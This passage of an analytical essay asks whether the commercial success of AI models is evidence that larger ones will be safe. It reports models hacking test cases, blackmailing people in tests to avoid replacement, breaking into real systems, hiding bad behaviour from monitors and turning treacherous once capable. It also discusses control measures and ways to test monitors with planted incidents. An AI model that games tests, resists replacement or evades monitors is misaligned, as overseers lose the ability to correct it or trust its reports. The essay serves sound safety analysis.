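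The accounts are anonymous, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the accounts describe the problem Anthropic warned about in its report, and the sources work with models that outsiders can't examine. If the accounts are even roughly right, the good behavior of released models is a poor guide to how unreleased ones behave.

### The case that the process worked

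The same events can support a more hopeful conclusion. The companies and their testers found these failures during tests, published them, and stopped some training while both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and moved about 150 engineers to security work.

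Both companies also say they are prepared to slow down. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. It also made the fair point that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

This is a reasonable defense of the companies' response, and a better argument for continuing than earlier models' good behavior. It relies on the companies' ability to find and fix faults, which outsiders can at least partly check. But the fixes came after models had reached other people's systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing." Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that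 development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

Companies could make experience with earlier models more informative. In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic make more advance predictions about a model's performance. A company could also predict behavior by writing down, before training a larger model, how often it expects the model to break rules in a fixed set of tests, and publishing the result afterwards. Suppose a company that understands how behavior changes with scale gets such a forecast right 80% of the time, and one that doesn't gets it right 40% of the time. Five correct forecasts in a row would be 32 times as likely from the first company.

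## Arguments about AI strategy that rest on commercial success

Until AI companies publish such forecasts, people who argue about how fast to build AI have to rely on other evidence, and the commercial success of today's models is the easiest to see. Most of them defend or attack only one part of the inference from sales to safety: the claim that buyers would abandon an unsafe product, the conclusion that current models are reliable and controllable, or the forecast that larger models will be too.

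### Does the market reward safety?

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) published that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, and that businesses don't want a model that makes things up or gives harmful answers. In her view, safety and commercial success were "100% in alignment" until recently.

*Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reported some evidence that a reputation for security attracts business customers. The software company Salesforce moved closer to Anthropic because its customers in finance and health care thought Claude was more secure than rival models. Anthropic's revenue was then approaching a rate of $10 billion a year, more than ten times what it had earned in 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, added that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to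 consumers, because a company that depends on advertising has a reason to make its product addictive.

But Kahn also found that Claude was winning business customers "largely because it performs better than rivals" at tasks they care about, especially coding. Kate Jensen, who used to run Anthropic's sales, said that customers trust Claude to do what they ask. Both explanations are mostly about usefulness and reliability. If a bank's chatbot leaks secrets, all four conditions for sales to reveal danger hold: the bank suffers the harm, finds out fairly soon, knows which product to blame and can switch. But if the same model would quietly sabotage safety research inside the company that built it, the bank would never learn this and would have no reason to leave.

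Defenders can reply that both kinds of safety come from the same work. Dario Amodei describes "synergies" between safety research and building models that businesses want. That is probably true of much current research, since a model that ignores instructions is a problem for everyone. But revenue doesn't show whether a company's research covers both kinds of safety or fixes only the problems customers would notice.

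Daniela Amodei also said that safety and business have begun to conflict, because models now improve so fast that "the tension is about time." Anthropic withheld its Mythos models from general release while it worked on the risk of cyberattacks, even though customers wanted them. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei told a podcast in February that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made this harder. If the market fully rewarded safety, that work would have relieved the pressure.

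Suppose a company delays a model by three months to test it, and each month 10% of its remaining customers leave for a rival that didn't wait. The company will lose 27% of its customers. To replace them, it would have to attract as many new customers who value the tests, even though none of them can see what the tests prevented.

AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, who says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Anthropic would surely dispute the word "veneer". If Khlaaf is right, her criticism hurts the claim that commercial success is evidence of safety more than it hurts Anthropic, because customers couldn't tell that the safety they were paying for was superficial.

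### September 2026 as a test

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies needed to pace the development of their models. He warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

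These four people run or help run the companies that sell the most popular American models, and they know more about their products than any customer does. If strong sales showed that a technology was safe to scale, they should have been very confident that theirs was. Their worries were about future models, so they may still have thought the current ones were safe enough to sell. But they evidently didn't accept that the success of the current models meant larger versions would be safe.

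The companies calling for a slowdown may have had other motives. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture". A company might also exaggerate the danger of its next model to make it sound impressive. But Anthropic repeated the warning in its filing for a stock market listing, where exaggeration could harm the company. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits,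 so this is only modest evidence of what Anthropic believes.

Sacks's dare is a fair test of the market claim. If customers reward safety, a company that slows down alone should gain customers, or at least keep those it has. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company but would not pace its development alone. Anthropic also says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up AI development. A company that expected the market to reward caution would have less need for its competitors to be cautious too.

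Anthropic reasonably answers that slowing down alone might not make anyone safer. If one company waits and another builds the dangerous model anyway, the world faces the same danger a little later. Dario Amodei makes this point about China in his essay, and says that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. So Anthropic's refusal to act alone doesn't prove that it expected to lose customers, although the filing's warning about rivals suggests that it did.

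The customers' reaction is harder to interpret. Hornstein reported unease among startups that buy from the two companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. A startup might be uneasy because its supplier has just called the technology dangerous, as we would expect if the market claim were true. Or it might be uneasy because it built its business plan around a better model arriving in the spring, in which case it is punishing the supplier for being cautious.

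Spending doesn't settle the question either. Ramp, which provides company cards, tracks payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*, a Chinese article on AI spending, reported that these businesses' spending on AI usage hardly grew in August or September. The slowdown began a month before the calls for pacing, and Ramp's economist attributes it mainly to falling prices, so it is weak evidence of fear. The amount of AI that businesses used kept rising. These figures show no sign that many customers left, whatever they thought of the warnings.

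The same data showed that 1% of customers supply 80% of the two companies' business revenue, so the market that might reward safety is largely a few very heavy users. They can afford to test a model carefully before buying it, which supports Daniela Amodei's argument, but they will mostly test for their own needs.

### Learning by gradual release

In a 2025 statement of its approach to safety, OpenAI described AI progress as a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and argued that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, each release exposes faults while the stakes are still fairly low, and gives governments and the public time to adapt. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is an example of this process working. This case for releasing models gradually doesn't depend on buyers noticing danger.

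The argument holds only if faults appear soon after release, the developer can repair them, and the next model resembles the last one closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, grants all of this for current models. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) describes them as somewhat aligned, with surprising failures in use, and considers this roughly fine because the industry has learned to monitor the failures and work on them. But he doubts that it will stay fine as people hand more research over to AI systems and those systems begin to build large parts of their successors.

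Gradual release can fail even if every step is small, because the steps may leave too little time to learn from each one. Suppose a certain fault takes six months of use to become visible. A company that releases a new model every eight months will find the fault before it releases the next one. A company that releases a smaller upgrade every two months will have released three successors by then, all of which may share the fault.

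Another objection is that if a developer trains each model until the visible misbehavior stops, every model will eventually look well behaved, including one that has learned to misbehave only where nobody is looking. Defenders of gradual release reply that monitoring is imperfect but still useful, so there is a limit to how much less aligned a model can be than it looks. That seems right for failures that hurt users, who will complain, but it is less clear for behavior that a capable model has some reason to hide.

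The best reply to both objections is to make the steps smaller or the gaps between them longer, and to wait for the evidence from one model before building the next. This makes the case for gradual release a case for pacing. It does not support training a much stronger model and using it only inside the company, because the public then learns nothing from it.

### Proof in minor roles first

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organizations would require an AI system to prove reliable in minor roles long before giving it a consequential one. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible that breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down at once, so they would never let it run a factory.

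Their best example is the self-driving car. Developers improved the software, drove in slightly harder conditions, collected better data and improved the software again. The game-playing program AlphaZero went through a similar loop in hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the previous one.

The rule of three shows why promotion to higher-stakes roles should be slow. If each promotion makes a failure ten times as harmful, the failure rate has to fall by a factor of ten each time to keep the expected harm from rising, and the record needed to demonstrate that lower rate grows by the same factor. If 1,000 uses without failure are enough for the lowest role, the second needs 10,000 and the fifth needs 10 million. Most of those uses will also come from the easier role, so someone has to argue that they are relevant to the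 harder one.

Careful organizations behave this way, but others skip steps, as an example in the essay shows. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably use the case to explain why medicine has been slow to adopt complex models, but those hospitals had given the tool a consequential role before it had proved itself in a lesser one. American utilities did much the same when they ordered 1,000-megawatt reactors.

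AI developers may be the most important exception. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, says that people wrote most of the code for the company's alignment research by hand at the beginning of 2025. By the time he wrote *Alignment is not solved*, Claude was writing almost all of it. Helping to build and check the next generation of models is about as consequential a role as an AI could have, and Claude took it on in roughly a year, compared with two decades for the driverless car.

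Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people still review the work, and that where organizations skip steps, regulators should stop them. They also accept that a model might behave well until it has more power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Their argument is partly advice, which is very good, and partly a forecast, which depends on whether companies racing each other will follow that advice when giving a model more power looks profitable.

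### Alignment training that customers liked

Some alignment work has made products sell better. OpenAI's GPT-3 often continued users' text instead of doing what they asked. In 2022 the company trained a version called InstructGPT on people's judgments of its answers. Leike, who was then at OpenAI, told Fortune (2022) that human reviewers and early customers much preferred it, and OpenAI made it the default for all customers. In the company's tests, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of an original GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

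Researchers call the extra cost of aligning a model the alignment tax. For example, if a developer has to generate two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model's performance, the running cost doubles and the tax is 100%. A large tax would give companies a reason to skip alignment. The InstructGPT results suggested that the tax could be negative, because a customer could get better answers from a smaller, cheaper model, so even a company that cared only about money would have paid for the training.

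A comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that "alignment tax" covers several things, including how much alignment work adds to or takes away from a model's usefulness, and how much harder it is to build a safe version of a very advanced AI than a dangerous one. The first can be negative while the second remains large. Seatbelts that also made a car more comfortable would sell well, but their sales would not show how hard it is to make the car survive a fall from a bridge.

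Customers also reward alignment only when they can judge it. When a user asks for a short letter and gets one, the improvement is obvious. Raters can't tell as easily whether a 300-page analysis is honest, so training on their approval teaches the model to look right, and sycophancy is an early example.

Leike's account of 2025 contains evidence for both sides. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases", meaning it cheated to make code pass its tests. Programmers could see this, and some complained loudly. Yet Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, alongside that model, and Kahn reports that the tool greatly accelerated Claude's adoption. Customers put up with a visible alignment failure because the model was so useful. But Anthropic later produced better-behaved models, and the risk of losing programmers to a rival would have been a good reason to do so.

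Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became more aligned during 2025, as measured by an AI agent that tries to provoke misbehavior and another that judges the result. Leike still thinks researchers are working "on easy mode", since people can read and understand what current models produce. Once people can't do that, in his view, improving a model would feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

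### Bostrom's treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how a long commercial success could mislead everyone. In its scenario, AI first drives trucks and flies military drones. Investigators trace occasional accidents to the machines' errors of judgment. Smarter systems make fewer errors, so people learn from real data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is." By the time researchers are testing a far more general system, critics have a history of false alarms, and large industries depend on the technology. The new system also behaves better as it gets smarter, so the researchers release it, and it turns on them.

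Bostrom grants that the trucks really are safer and that buyers are right to want them. He disputes only the forecast that more intelligent systems will keep getting safer. More intelligence removes mistakes up to some level of capability, but beyond that level it helps a system with the wrong goals achieve them. Data from below that level can't show where it is, just as Ariane 4's flights couldn't reveal a number that its software was unable to handle.

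Bostrom gives two ways an AI could behave well at first and become dangerous later. In one, an AI with bad goals behaves well until it is strong enough to achieve them. In the other, the AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and at first it does so by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do this more reliably. Because the second AI was honest at first, testing its honesty then would not have revealed the danger.

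The obvious objection is that this argument fits any evidence. If misbehavior shows that an AI is dangerous and good behavior shows that it may be waiting for a chance to cause harm, no record could reassure anyone, and we might as well worry that today's models have been plotting for years. This is a serious problem, because someone who fully accepts the argument has stopped learning from experience.

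The argument needs only the narrower claim that good behavior by systems too weak to gain from behaving badly is poor evidence of safety. Other evidence could still be useful, such as examinations of a model's internal workings, or tests in which the model has good reason to think it could get away with behaving badly. These methods help less with the sponsor's AI, which has no bad intention to find until it thinks of the electrodes.

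### Barnett's reply from language models

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, thinks language models are already evidence against Bostrom's story. Around 2015, many people expected it to be hard to build a general AI that follows human intentions. Barnett argues that language models are general in a weak sense and do what their users want. They can explain what would happen if someone switched them off, but they let people do it. He concludes that everyone should now think alignment is somewhat easier than they did before, though not that it is solved.

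Critics reply that Bostrom predicted that AIs would behave well while they are weak. If a weak AI would behave well under both theories, its good behavior has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely favors either theory. Barnett answers that Bostrom's main example was an AI that only pretends to be good, and that hardly anyone thinks the models of the time were pretending. The critics then point to an AI that sincerely pleases its sponsor until it is smart enough to do something terrible, which they think plausibly describes current models.

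Both sides seem partly right, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose someone starts with a 40% chance that alignment will stay manageable, a 30% chance that AI systems will scheme as soon as they are general enough, and a 30% chance that they will be sincere at first and scheme later. General models then appear that do what users want and show no sign of a long-term plan. Suppose the chance of seeing such models was 90% if alignment stays manageable, 10% if general systems scheme early, and 90% if they scheme only later.

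| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment stays manageable | 40% | 55% |
| AI systems scheme as soon as they are general | 30% | 5% |
| AI systems are sincere at first and turn later | 30% | 41% |

The total chance of trouble falls from 60% to about 45%, so Barnett is right that the evidence should make people more hopeful. But nearly all the remaining danger is of a kind this evidence can't reveal. More years of obedient models at the same level of ability would hardly change the numbers.

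The critics also objected that the models of that time, such as GPT-4, could barely act on their own, so they weren't the kind of system Bostrom had in mind. Barnett predicted that over the next few years models would become much better at acting independently while staying about as willing to accept correction. The results so far are mixed. Leike reports that most of the early models trained heavily by trial and error would blackmail people in tests to avoid being replaced, but that Anthropic's models have almost never done so since Sonnet 4.5. The far more capable models that broke into real computer systems in 2026 seem to have been trying to finish narrow tasks rather than resist their developers. This fits Barnett's prediction about correction better than it fits the claim that models do what people want and almost nothing more.

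### Attractive to deploy and hard to measure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used AI's commercial appeal as a premise in arguing that AI could be dangerous. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the existential risk by 2070 into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, acts and understands its situation at an advanced level | 65% |
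| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power than to build a power-seeking kind that is at least superficially attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. The market matters most to the third claim. Daniela Amodei would say that unsafe systems are not attractive to deploy, or not for long. Carlsmith's argument requires only that they look attractive until enough people have deployed them. If the market detected hidden faults well enough to lower the probability of this claim from 40% to 10%, the total would fall to about 1.3%. If buyers could see only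 usefulness and the probability were 80%, the total would be about 10%.

One can object that six separate probabilities make guesses look more precise than they are, and that companies would surely respond to the first signs of trouble. Carlsmith's 40% estimate already allows for the second objection, since it leaves a 60% chance that safe systems will not be much harder to build. The disagreement is over how much a system's outward behavior reveals about its safety.

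Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity funder Open Philanthropy, explains why commercial success might reveal little about safety. In a fictional scenario in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, early customer service AIs give false information and offend people. Companies train them to stop, the problems become much rarer, and some people celebrate because "it turns out that the market takes care of it". Karnofsky replies that training an AI to behave in ways that look safer may remove the visible problems without reducing the large risks.

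Karnofsky gives four reasons why AI safety is hard to measure. An AI may seem safe because it is good at hiding bad behavior, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed clean because he was good at hiding his drug use. It may behave well only while people are in control, as two of King Lear's daughters did while he was king. Today's AI may also be too simple to show the behavior that matters, so testing it may be like studying human medicine using only mice. Finally, nobody has any experience of minds far more capable than our own.

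Commercial success can't establish that more capable AI models will be safe. Customers use a model while people are still in charge, and they see only what it shows them. METR found that the low risk from Anthropic's models came mainly from their limited capabilities, so that low risk may not carry over to more capable models.

In Karnofsky's scenario, an optimist presents a chart showing fewer concerning incidents with each generation of AI, and extends the line towards zero. A colleague replies that the AIs may be getting better at not being caught. The chart can look the same whether the AIs are becoming safer or better at hiding incidents, as in this invented example with incidents per million uses.

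| Generation | Recorded incidents | Real incidents if monitors always catch 80% | Share caught if there are always 100 real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 20% |
| 4 | 10 | 12.5 | 10% |

A company could plant incidents to find out whether a fall in complaints reflects a real improvement or a failure to detect problems. It could train a model to misbehave on purpose and hide 100 of that model's actions among ordinary work. If its monitors catch about 80, they are still good and the improvement is probably real. If they catch about 10, the fall in complaints is not evidence of improvement. This test would be far more informative than another year of falling complaints, although planted incidents may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

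Leike also describes progress on the Armstrong problem. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and removed that data. The final model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Karnofsky could reply, and Leike would agree, that this worked on a model whose workings people could still partly follow.

### When adoption itself does the harm

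All of these arguments assume that the danger comes from an AI that does something its users don't want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to disaster in which every AI system does what its buyer asks. Governments and companies have usually had to take some account of ordinary people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can fill nearly all of these roles more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and people will have less influence over them. This can happen without any AI deceiving anyone or any single event that looks like a catastrophe.

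Buying a product can make sense for each firm even when it leaves all of them worse off. Suppose 100 firms can each save $1 million by replacing their staff, and each replacement costs society $1.5 million in lost wages and tax revenue, spread evenly over all 100 firms. A firm that replaces its staff gains $1 million and bears only $15,000 of the resulting cost, so all of them do it. Each then gains $1 million but loses $1.5 million. The product works perfectly and every buyer renews, because a firm that stopped using it would lose the savings and still bear its share of the cost of the other firms' replacements.

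Revenue in this case measures how far the harm has gone. Kulveit and colleagues reject the original inference's assumption that harm would drive buyers away, because these buyers have no reason to leave. They could accept that the products are reliable, and even that larger versions will be, and still expect a terrible outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking AI, and they expect the change to take decades. Factories began to use electric power in the 1880s, but the productivity gains took about 40 years because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. They also warn against reading too much into the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. A slow change would give voters time to notice what they were losing and to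 tax or regulate AI.

History supports arguments from commercial success, because earlier machines replaced some kinds of work and created others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may be the first technology able to do the new jobs too, including checking AI's work. They also think the institutions that would have to respond are among those that will depend less on the public. Past sales and past automation can't settle this. It would be more useful to know whether the people meant to check AI's work can still overrule it, and whether they do.

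### Which steps remain in dispute

| Part of the original inference | Who relies on it | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers would leave a product that was unreliable or hard to control | Daniela Amodei | Carlsmith, for hidden faults; Kulveit and colleagues, for harm to society |
| Current models are reliable and controllable | Barnett and, with reservations, Leike | Karnofsky, who thinks tests can't yet show it |
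| Larger models will be too | OpenAI, if the steps are small; Narayanan and Kapoor, if each system earns its promotion | Bostrom, and Clark if today's methods don't improve |

The two sides disagree less about current models than their conclusions suggest. Evan Hubinger, who calls alignment a hard and unsolved problem, wrote as evhub that it would be a close call to choose between the values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average person after each had reflected carefully. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are more aligned on several measures, but that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. If greater capability makes a failure ten times as harmful and better alignment makes it only a third as likely, expected harm still more than triples.

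They also largely agree that the burden of proof is on developers. Leike (2022), among the most optimistic people in this debate, says in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that developers must always show that a new system is sufficiently aligned, and can't leave it to critics to show that something has changed since the last one. Arguing from commercial success puts that burden on critics, because it treats the next model as safe until someone finds a difference.
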